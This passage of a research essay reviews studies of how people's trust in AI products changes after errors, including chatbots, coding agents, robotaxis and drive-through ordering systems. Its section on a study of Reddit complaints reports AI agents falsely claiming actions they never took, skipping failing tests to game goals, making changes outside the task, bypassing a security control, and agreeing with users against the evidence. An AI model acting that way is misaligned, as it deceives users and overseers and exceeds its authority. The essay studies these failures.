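$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{good})+P(\text{failure}\mid\text{bad})}$$

Suppose also that good systems rarely fail on easy tasks, and that both kinds often fail on hard ones:

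| | Good systems that fail | Bad systems that fail | Chance that a system is good after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Hard task | 40% | 80% | 33% |

A bad system is ten times as likely as a good one to fail the easy task, but only twice as likely to fail the hard one. Failing the easy task is therefore much stronger evidence that the system is bad.

This reasoning works well for people. A student who cannot add will almost certainly struggle with calculus. For an AI product, it holds only if good AI systems rarely fail on tasks that people find easy. Suppose instead that a good system fails on 20% of tasks and a bad one on 40%, regardless of how hard people find them. Then a system that fails any task has a 33% chance of being good. Someone who judges the system as they would a student will put that chance at 9% after it fails an easy task, and may give up a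 product that is probably worth another try.

The same error can also make people trust a system too much. By the student's standard, the chance that the system is good rises to 75% after it succeeds on a hard task, because good systems succeed on such tasks 60% of the time and bad ones 20%. If how hard a task is for humans is irrelevant, the chance should be 57%.

### Maths problems and a parenting chatbot

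In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people make this mistake, which they call human projection. They collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and defined each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard.

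They then paid 911 people small amounts to predict how likely ChatGPT was to solve particular problems. Participants expected it to succeed about 90% of the time on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people, who made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, thought difficulty mattered about twice as much. So people did not treat ChatGPT exactly like a person, but they still relied on difficulty, which did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve these problems.

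Next, each participant saw the result of one problem and revised a prediction about another. ChatGPT's failures lowered their expectations more when the problem was easy, as the theory predicts, but the effect was small. Each extra percentage point of difficulty reduced the drop by 0.076 points. The easy and hard problems that ChatGPT failed were about 68 points apart in difficulty, so failing an easy problem lowered expectations only about 5 points more than failing a hard one. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, since by the same calculation, solving a hard problem raised expectations about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

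Another experiment gave people much more experience. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants chose either a human or an AI to solve a maths problem and then learned whether their choice had succeeded. Labels showed which of two groups each problem came from:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems easy for people | 78% correct | 66% correct |
| Problems hard for people | 23% correct | 66% correct |

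The best final choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 55% of participants chose this arrangement and 34% gave the AI all the problems. When the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box", 73% chose the best arrangement and 15% gave the AI all the problems. The AI's success on the hard problems seems to have convinced some people that it was better at the easy ones too, and a humanlike presentation made this more likely.

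Over-reliance lowered accuracy only a little in this experiment. Using the AI for everything gave 66% correct answers, compared with 72% for the best arrangement and about 51% for using only humans. Dreyfuss and Raux chose success rates that made over-reliance likely, so the 34% of people who used the named AI for everything does not show how common over-reliance is elsewhere. The comparison between the two presentations is more informative, though it rests on small numbers, with about 20 of 59 people using the named AI for everything and 9 of 58 doing so with the black box.

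Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one it was asked. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat would be useless, but a person could have misread the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food would be just as useless and much stranger.

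The researchers found pairs of real conversations like these, in which parents had rated both answers as equally useless but one as much more reasonable. They showed the reasonable failures to 451 current or expectant parents and the unreasonable ones to another 454. The unreasonable failures reduced trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. The researchers later used IP addresses to check who had gone on to use Dewey, and found that 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second had done so.

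The difference in choices is solid evidence that strange answers put people off. With groups of this size, the true difference is probably between about 4 and 16 percentage points. The evidence on later use is much weaker because it comes from about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other. Matching people by internet address may also have missed those who switched devices or networks.

Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who rejected it may have passed up a good source of advice. But they saw examples of its failures and had no way to learn how rare these were. A product's first users are in a similar position when a screenshot of an odd output spreads online.

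### An experiment with no clear penalty for easy errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern in people's willingness to pay for an AI tool. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results, and recruited 577 US adults. The tool drew diagrams from written instructions, with boxes and arrows like those in a project plan. The experiment had two phases:

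1. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.
2. Participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. A success paid 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool.

Under this rule, it makes sense for participants to bid exactly what the chance to use the tool is worth to them, because the bid affects whether they get to use it but not how much they pay.

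More errors lowered the bids only mildly, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They may have bid less than this after one error because they had to write the instructions themselves and doubted they could do it well. But they still valued the tool after watching it fail half the time, bidding nearly the full 25 cents.

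The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones. The difference, just over 1 cent before rounding, was not statistically significant, and multiple errors did not increase it.

### Testing explanations for the different results

The two results conflict less when they are put in the same units. In the maths experiment, an easy failure lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. With a 50-cent prize, that difference is worth about 2.6 cents. The bids in Anthis and colleagues' experiment are consistent with any effect up to about 3 or 4 cents, so they could easily have missed an effect that small.

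The two experiments also gave people different evidence. Participants in the maths experiment saw one result before revising their prediction, but those in the diagram experiment saw ten. Anyone who watched the tool fail on easy diagrams also watched it succeed on hard ones, which is good news about the tool. The earlier example can show how much this matters:

| What the observer sees | Likelihood for a good system divided by that for a bad one | Chance that the system is good |
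|---|---|---|
| Easy failure | 0.1 | 9% |
| Hard failure | 0.5 | 33% |
| Easy failure and hard success | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 23% |
| Hard failure and easy success | 0.5 × 1.225 = 0.61 | 38% |

The gap between an easy failure and a hard one falls from 24 percentage points to 15 when the observer also sees the other result. The gap disappears in the Rasch model, a standard way to score exams that sets the odds of a correct answer to ability divided by difficulty. Under this model, two students who attempt the same questions and get the same number right are given the same ability, whichever questions they missed. So someone who judged the tool exactly as an examiner judges a student could reach the same conclusion after three easy errors as after three hard ones. The diagram experiment was therefore a weak test of whether people judge AI by human standards.

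This explanation fits the target detection results less well, because people distrusted the aid that missed easy targets even though it found difficult ones. But people can see when an aid misses an obvious target, and may not notice when it misses a faint one. The diagram experiment, by contrast, made every error obvious. In everyday use, people will also catch more errors on tasks they find easy, so they may distrust a product for those errors while overlooking many of its errors on hard tasks.

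Anthis and colleagues suggest that easy errors may change what people believe without changing what they pay. In their questionnaire, expectations of how useful AI would be fell slightly more after easy errors, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.036 on a one-sided test). A gap between belief and action also can't be the whole explanation, because the strange parenting answers changed what people chose to do.

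A better explanation for the parenting result is that the experiment varied how strange the failure was, not how easy the task was, since both answers in each pair responded to the same question. A person who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food may conclude that the chatbot did not understand the question at all. Failing to draw a three-box diagram does not necessarily give that impression. The diagrams also covered a narrower range of difficulty than the maths problems. They had three to seven boxes, and most people could draw any of them by hand, but about 77% of people failed the hard maths problems that ChatGPT had failed.

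Whether users can learn the pattern of errors may also matter. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, so they could easily notice where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with errors that follow a hidden pattern or no pattern, which they expect to reduce reliance more than easy errors do. That would be consistent with the results from Marvin, the simulated assembly-line assistant, whose users made better choices when its errors followed a simple rule.

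People who know that AI can fail on simple tasks may be less surprised when it does. After five errors, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less if the errors were on easy tasks. Participants who read or watched things about AI more often showed no such difference. The researchers found this by exploring the data afterwards, and only in the group that saw five errors, so another experiment should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

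The experiments provide good evidence that failing at easy tasks lowers people's opinion of an AI product somewhat more than failing at hard ones, but weak evidence that this alone makes people use it less. An experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022), which Anthis and colleagues also cite, adds to the evidence about opinion but not about use. People in it judged a model to be less accurate when its errors fell on tasks described as easy.

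### How far people generalise from one answer

An error matters more if it changes how well people expect the AI to do on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses 18,972 judgements to study when this happens. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including academic subjects, law, and puzzles.

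For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, an answer about a television comedy did not affect their expectations about arithmetic. When the questions seemed related, as with chemistry and metabolism, a wrong answer often changed their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these reactions and applied it to 10,000 random pairs. On average, the model predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

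One bad answer is unlikely to make people distrust a chatbot on every subject. That is sensible, but people can misjudge which questions are related. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions three players held on a football team. People who saw that answer became more confident that the model would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can do worse in use for this reason. Suppose one model can answer only arithmetic questions, while another can answer arithmetic and advanced calculus questions but not basic calculus. A user who knows the weaker model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it is always right. A user who sees the stronger model handle advanced calculus may also give it basic calculus. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the stronger model will then be wrong a third of the time.

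To measure this effect, they scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For one question, the score is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, $b$ is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and $\alpha$ is how much more it matters to avoid a wrong answer than to use a right one. Someone with this $\alpha$ should use the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The researchers divided the total by its highest possible value, so a perfect match scores 1:

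| Model | Used when people are at least 50% confident | Used when people are at least 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models tested at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the differences at 99% are tiny and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and predicted beliefs. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. The scores imply that people gave these answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. The results more firmly support the conclusion that people could not anticipate the failures of any of these models, all of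 which are now old. Greater accuracy makes failures less frequent without making the remaining ones easier to foresee.

### Relying too much on a product that usually works

People can also trust a product too much because they have seen few or no errors. Automation researchers call one form of this overtrust "complacency". Someone supervising a system that has worked for a long time may stop checking it closely and lose track of what it is doing. They are then more likely to miss a failure or catch it late, and may struggle to take over.

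Checking less can be sensible when errors are easy to fix. Suppose a clerk needs 30 seconds to check a program's work on an invoice, and each error that slips through takes an hour to fix. Checking saves time as long as more than one invoice in 120 contains an error. If the program improves until it makes an error on only one invoice in 1,000, the clerk will spend more than eight hours checking for each hour saved. The clerk then has good reason to stop, but will miss nearly every remaining error. Stopping is dangerous if one of those errors could lose the firm its largest customer or, in another job, kill a patient.

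Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied over-reliance among doctors. Each doctor diagnosed 30 written cases, first alone and then with a diagnosis from a simulated AI assistant, which also stated its confidence. After each case, the doctor learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the assistant was right 71% of the time. The researchers looked at cases where the doctor had initially disagreed with it:

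- When the assistant was wrong, doctors switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower.
- When the assistant was right, doctors kept their own wrong diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Trust was therefore associated with both kinds of mistake. Rejecting good advice was more common, even among doctors whose trust was not low. But the experiment does not prove that trust caused the mistakes, because the researchers measured trust rather than assigning it. Doctors who are unsure of their own judgement may both trust the assistant more and switch more often. The sample was also small, with 20 doctors in each condition and only about 170 wrong diagnoses to accept or reject.

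These doctors had little time to become complacent. They saw the assistant fail on nearly three in ten cases and learned the result each time. A doctor who has used an accurate assistant for a year without noticing an error might be much more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, but an experiment with 30 cases cannot test this.

Knowledge of AI may protect people from over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how members of the US public and cadets at West Point, the army's officer academy, used AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. Both groups rejected nearly half of the correct advice (44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public), so the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of all advice.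 However, cadets also differ from the public in age, education and training, any of which could have helped them.

Training alone may not be enough when a product's limits are hard to see. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which highly trained consultants became less productive overall with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

A product could also try to correct its users' trust as they work. Srinivasan and Thomason had the assistant give reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause before deciding reduced over-reliance but did not stop them from rejecting good advice. Both methods depended on users reporting their trust after every decision. The researchers could not predict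 trust accurately from behaviour alone, so a real product would have to keep asking users or find a better way to estimate it.

### Whether trust recovers

Even someone who weighs evidence perfectly would lose trust faster than they regained it. In the earlier example, one failure on an easy task reduced the chance that a system was good from 50% to 9%. Each success on an easy task is only weak evidence that the system is good, because bad systems also succeed on 80% of easy tasks. It would take 12 successes in a row on easy tasks, or three on hard tasks, to bring the chance back above 50%. A product that loses a user's trust through a simple mistake may therefore need many successes on easy tasks, or a few on hard ones, to regain it.

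To regain confidence in a product after an error, users have to see it work. Someone who stops using it after the error never learns that it would have worked the next 12 times. Most participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments made one choice and received no more feedback until the end, so those experiments show how people lose confidence but not whether they would have regained it.

Trust in a system may not recover even when people keep using it and it improves. In one experiment, participants used an automated system over 300 trials. Trust declined in the group whose system improved from 50% to 100% reliability, but rose in the group whose system improved from 70% to 100%. This suggests that a poor start can outweigh later improvement, although two groups are too few to show how poor the start must be. Companies therefore have a reason not to release an unreliable product and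 rely on updates to regain people's trust.

Explaining why a product might err can increase users' trust without making that trust better calibrated. Dzindolet and colleagues found that the students who looked for camouflaged soldiers trusted the aid more and relied on it more when they knew why it might err, even when it did not deserve the trust. A warning that tells users when the product fails, such as a label that says to enter handwritten invoices yourself, is more useful because they can act on it.

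In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up to the experiments on student forecasts, people were also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could slightly modify its results. Allowing small changes may be easier than eliminating errors, but it suits forecasts and drafts better than driverless cars, whose passengers cannot adjust each decision.

People may lose trust after an error even if it is corrected before it does harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. Depending on the version, the adviser corrected it alone, the adviser asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or an AI assistant monitoring the conversation flagged the problem automatically. Every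 participant ended up with a valid schedule.

People trusted the adviser less after an error, even when the AI assistant caught it, and were less willing to use that adviser again. They did not trust the assistant any more for catching the error. A company that adds an AI check to a human service may therefore prevent harm without getting credit for it, and customers may lose trust in its staff over mistakes they would otherwise never have seen.

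The loss of trust was smallest when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but the differences between the versions were not statistically significant. Each of the six versions was tested on about 26 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also lasted one session, so it cannot show what happens after several good sessions. Kim and colleagues cite Han and Ko (2025), who found that trust fell sharply after an obvious error and that later corrections partly restored it.

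## What users report, and whether they keep using the product

Most people in those experiments used a product for less than an hour. People who use one at work or on the way home have months to discover its faults, and can stop using it if the faults cause too much trouble. Researchers can study these users through their complaints, survey answers and use of the product.

### Complaints about AI agents

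A user who hands a task to an AI agent cares how the agent does it as well as whether it finishes. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way that its user did not expect or want. An agent that cannot solve a coding problem doesn't count, but one that falsely claims to have solved it does. They collected the failures in four steps:

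1. Gather 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents and language models, written between January 2025 and June 2026.
2. Read posts from each community until 15 of them describe a failure, and sort those 120 posts into categories.
3. Have a language model search larger and larger samples for failures that fit no category, until it finds no new kinds. This added six categories, for a total of 23.
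4. Have the model label all the posts.

The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted the 23 categories into seven groups:

| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | Runs on without making progress | 29.0% |
| Instructions and plans | Ignores an explicit instruction | 26.8% |
| False accounts | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
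| Limits of authority | Makes changes outside the task | 15.7% |
| Manner towards the user | Agrees with the user against the evidence | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Reveals a customer's name to a stranger | 2.5% |
| Gaming the goal | Skips failing tests instead of fixing the code | 1.9% |

The 4,367 posts are good evidence that a kind of failure exists, but weak evidence of how common it is. They make up 2.7% of the total, but this may not be the rate at which agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks these people had given to agents. People are also more likely to post about a failure that annoyed or surprised them. In a check against human labels, the model found only about two-thirds of the failures that people had identified.

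Mittal and colleagues confirmed this with a second study, in which 73 experienced users each read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 failures. The users said whether they had experienced each one:

| Failure | Share of failures in Reddit posts | Users who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
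| Exposes information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Games the goal | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Agrees with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |

Across all 23 categories, how often people posted about a failure barely correlated with how many users had experienced it (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Users' memories were no more reliable. Before showing the 73 users any scenarios, the researchers asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned flattery, though most of those who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. Scenarios have the opposite weakness, because they may lead people to count events that were only loosely similar.

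### Severe failures and the decision to delegate again

The same users rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. They gave the highest severity, 4.24, to an agent that bypasses a security control. Only 5 of 17 reported experiencing this, but the true number may be higher because users can report only the failures they notice.

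Part of this correlation may come from who did the rating. Compared with people who had experienced a failure, those who had not but thought it plausible rated it as more severe and harder to notice. Most ratings of the rarest failures came from people who had not experienced them, which would make those failures look both severe and hard to notice. The ratings also measure what people expect to notice, so a stronger test would be to plant failures in an agent's work and count how many its users catch.

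Users who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than users who thought the failure plausible but had not experienced it, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. They also rated the failure as less severe. This does not prove that experiencing a failure makes people more tolerant. Mittal and colleagues recruited people who use agents often, so the study missed anyone who had given up after a bad failure. The failures that the participants remembered may also have been mild.

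Another plausible explanation is that experienced users had learned how to deal with the failures. Their most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions. After false accounts or gaming, they tended to check the work themselves. One user, whose agent had changed more than it should, discarded the changes and made the correction by hand. The user now reads every change before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary, but was still somewhat likely to delegate again.

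### Unreliability is the most common worry

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview conducted by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the answers of 80,508 people in 159 countries. The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of people, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). People answered in their own words, so more might have agreed that unreliability concerned them if the interviewer had suggested it.

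In Anthropic's interviews, 37% of people said at some point that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions, and about four in five of them had seen it happen. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability themselves, yet lawyers were the most likely to say that AI had improved their decisions.

Concern about jobs and the economy best predicted people's overall opinion of AI, though it was not the most common worry. Many of these users seem to tolerate unreliability. But they were all active users of Claude, so the interviews, like the study of agents, left out people who had stopped using it because of errors.

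In a study of Americans, Anthropic found that only 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This measures trust in companies, and people can distrust a company while relying on its product. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million that October.

### Software developers use AI more, but check its work

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that the 2025 survey received 49,009 responses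 between May 29 and June 23.

In 2026 trust seemed to recover dramatically. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, reports that more than 87% of developers had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. (The Decoder's figure for that year was slightly higher.) But the new survey asked how much people trust the output "as part of your workflow" and offered these answers:

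| Answer | Share of 14,304 developers |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes every developer who expressed some trust, even those who trust only output that is easy to verify. A developer in that last group could reasonably have said in 2025 that they did not trust the tools' accuracy, so the two figures cannot show whether trust rose. The 2026 question is still more useful than the old one because it covers when developers trust the tools. Only about one in 15 trusts them with important decisions.

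Developers' use of AI fits these answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. When developers work with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers depend on. Caution could explain the low figure, but so could the fact that some developers never do that kind of work. Still, Daws's *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (2026) reports that people still decide which code reaches customers by checking it manually.

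These percentages describe people who chose to answer. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In 2026 the survey also changed its question about AI use and received far fewer responses than in 2025. If developers who now ask a chatbot for help have stopped visiting the site, the survey could understate how many use AI.

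### Most people fear driverless cars, and few have ridden in one

The Pew Research Center surveyed a representative sample of 5,119 American adults about driverless cars in February 2026. In the survey, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

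AAA, the US motoring organisation, has asked drivers about their fear of self-driving vehicles for years. Teslarati (2024) gives the results for 2021 to 2024, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) the result for January 2025:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles | 54% | 55% | 68% | 66% | 61% |

Kelley Blue Book reports a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points for the 2025 survey. If the other years had a similar margin, a change between two surveys would have to exceed about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. The rise in 2023 clearly exceeds that. The 7-point fall from 2023 to 2025 just exceeds it, though neither year's drop does on its own.

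Other surveys with different questions also find little enthusiasm for driverless cars. The research firm J.D. Power found that 58% of US consumers could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024, but its *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that their confidence did not keep pace. Knowing what the technology is does not seem to be enough to make people trust it. CBT News' *Trust gap continues to slow autonomous vehicle adoption, JD Power finds* (2026) reports that people were more interested in low-risk uses than in driverless cars for their own travel. In Britain, 73% of people are uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share among the eight countries in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*.

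Use grew quickly over this period. Waymo reported more than 14 million trips in 2025, over three times as many as in 2024. Its cars drove about 50 million more miles in three months in the spring of 2026. This growth does not contradict the surveys, because a small minority of people can fill a fleet of a few thousand cars.

Only 5% of the adults in the Pew survey had ever taken a driverless ride, so nearly all the opinions came from people who hadn't. Among those who had, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable doing it again, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. J.D. Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) reports a similar gap, with 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi confident in the technology, 56 points more than people who hadn't. The rides may have reassured them, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to take one. A researcher could separate these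 explanations by offering free rides to randomly chosen people and asking everyone the same questions afterwards.

### Before and after a publicised failure

Few studies measure trust just before and just after a well-known failure, and even fewer measure use. One of the closest comparisons comes from surveys taken before and after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In late 2017, 63% of US drivers told AAA that they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. By the spring of 2018 the figure was 73%, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). The Uber crash is a likely cause of the increase, but a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died in a crash in March, and the surveys had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news.

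The Cruise crash in San Francisco had no such visible effect. AAA published its 2023 result, with the 13-point rise in fear, about seven months before that crash, so the crash cannot explain the rise. In the next survey, a few months after the crash, fear was 2 points lower. Any lasting effect on national opinion was too small for this survey to detect. AAA's head of automotive research linked the earlier rise to other high-profile crashes. J.D. Power (2023) blamed media coverage of failures and people's lack of knowledge when its index of readiness for automated vehicles fell from 42 to 37 out of 100 over two years. Both explanations are plausible, but neither organisation tested them by comparing people who had seen the coverage with people who had not.

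YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Bad publicity about school buses, floods and blocked streets may have hurt its image, while its expansion gave more people a reason to consider a ride. A company that looked only at its reputation would have expected bookings to fall, and the damage to its reputation would not have shown up in bookings data.

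### Why McDonald's and Taco Bell reconsidered AI order-taking

Withdrawing a product can show which failures a company won't tolerate, if the company gives its real reasons. McDonald's tested an automated order-taker from IBM at more than 100 US drive-throughs. In June 2024 it told franchisees that it would switch the system off by the end of July. Customers had posted videos of the system producing absurd orders, including ice cream with bacon, and news reports often gave these errors as the reason for the shutdown. But McDonald's said that the test had had successes, that it wanted to explore other voice-ordering systems, and that it still expected to use the technology in future.

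In 2021 the chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said that the system got about 85% of orders right at ten restaurants in Chicago, and that staff had to step in on about a fifth of orders. Accuracy may have improved by 2024, but a system that gets about one order in seven wrong is unreliable in ordinary use. The case is therefore weak evidence about rare failures, even though the failures that became famous were strange.

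Taco Bell was using AI to take orders at more than 500 drive-throughs by August 2025, when a video spread of a customer ordering 18,000 cups of water. A limit on quantities could have blocked this adversarial input. Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal that the company was reconsidering where to use the system, and that people might do better at busy restaurants with long queues. So the company was thinking of limiting the system's use rather than abandoning it.

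Both companies had reasons to avoid criticising a supplier or their own decisions, so their explanations may be incomplete. Both also had employees with headsets who could take over at once. A company without such employees might have kept a system with the same error rate.

### Does narrow reliability slow adoption?

AI coding tools spread while developers' trust in them fell, and Waymo's trips more than tripled while most Americans were afraid to take one. If users respond to failures outside ordinary use, those failures may still have slowed the spread of these products, but no figures show by how much. People clearly can have good reasons to keep using a product that sometimes fails.

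One reason users keep using a product that sometimes fails is that they check its work. Suppose a programmer would need 60 minutes to do a task alone. If an agent does it instead, the programmer spends 15 minutes reviewing the result, and one time in five the work is bad and the programmer has to do the whole task by hand. The programmer then spends an average of $15 + 0.2 \times 60 = 27$ minutes, less than half the time the task would take without the agent. When users review the work, most failures waste some time but do no other harm.

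This depends on catching the failures. If $p$ is the chance of a failure, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, $r$ the time to review, $t$ the time to do the task by hand and $L$ the time lost to a failure that slips through, then

$$\text{average time per task} = r + p\,\bigl[d\,t + (1-d)\,L\bigr]$$

Suppose each missed failure takes 40 hours to repair. A programmer who catches 99% of failures spends only about 32 minutes per task on average, while one who catches 90% spends about 74 minutes and would do better without the agent. If Mittal and colleagues' users are right that the worst failures are the hardest to notice, review is least likely to catch the failures that do the most damage.

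Review also takes time that users may not have expected to spend. In Anthropic's interviews, 37% of people said that AI had saved them time, but 17% had experienced the opposite, for instance because they had to verify its work or their employer expected more of them. The argument that coding assistants spread because people check their work is still strong. Code is easier to check than many other products' output, since a programmer can read it, run it and undo it. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't review a turn before the car makes it, and watching the road for the whole trip would defeat much of the purpose.

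Users can also confine a product to tasks where failure would do little harm. A third of the developers in the 2026 survey trusted AI only for low-risk tasks or for tasks with no important decisions. This slows adoption in a way that does not show up in a count of users, because someone who uses AI every day for test code but never for a payment system still counts as a daily user.

Some people have no good alternative to AI. A man in Argentina told Anthropic's interviewer that he turned to it at three in the morning, when his wife was asleep and his psychologist was unavailable. Others may have little choice because their employers expect them to use AI. It is unclear how many users are in either position, since the surveys of developers measured how often people use AI but not whether they could refuse.

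Most users may never experience a rare failure. If something goes badly wrong on one robotaxi trip in 10,000, a passenger who takes 50 trips a year has a 0.5% chance of experiencing it that year. Nearly all regular passengers will therefore judge the product by trips without such a failure, while someone who has never ridden may know it mainly from a video of a trip that went wrong. This could partly explain why riders are more comfortable with robotaxis than other people are. It also suggests that a rare failure may do more to keep new users away than to make existing users leave.

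Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that the public applies a double standard to self-driving cars, and that this leads to deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, points out that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and that such deaths on the day of San Francisco's blackout did not make the news. Nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare self-driving cars with an idealised version of themselves.

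The comparison with 115 deaths doesn't account for miles driven. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers covering as many miles as Waymo's cars did in the spring of 2026 would cause about one death every five and a half months. A fleet of that size would therefore be expected to go a day without a death, regardless of how safely it drives. Slotkin's better evidence is Waymo's low rate of serious crashes, which supports the claim that people fear these cars more than their record justifies.

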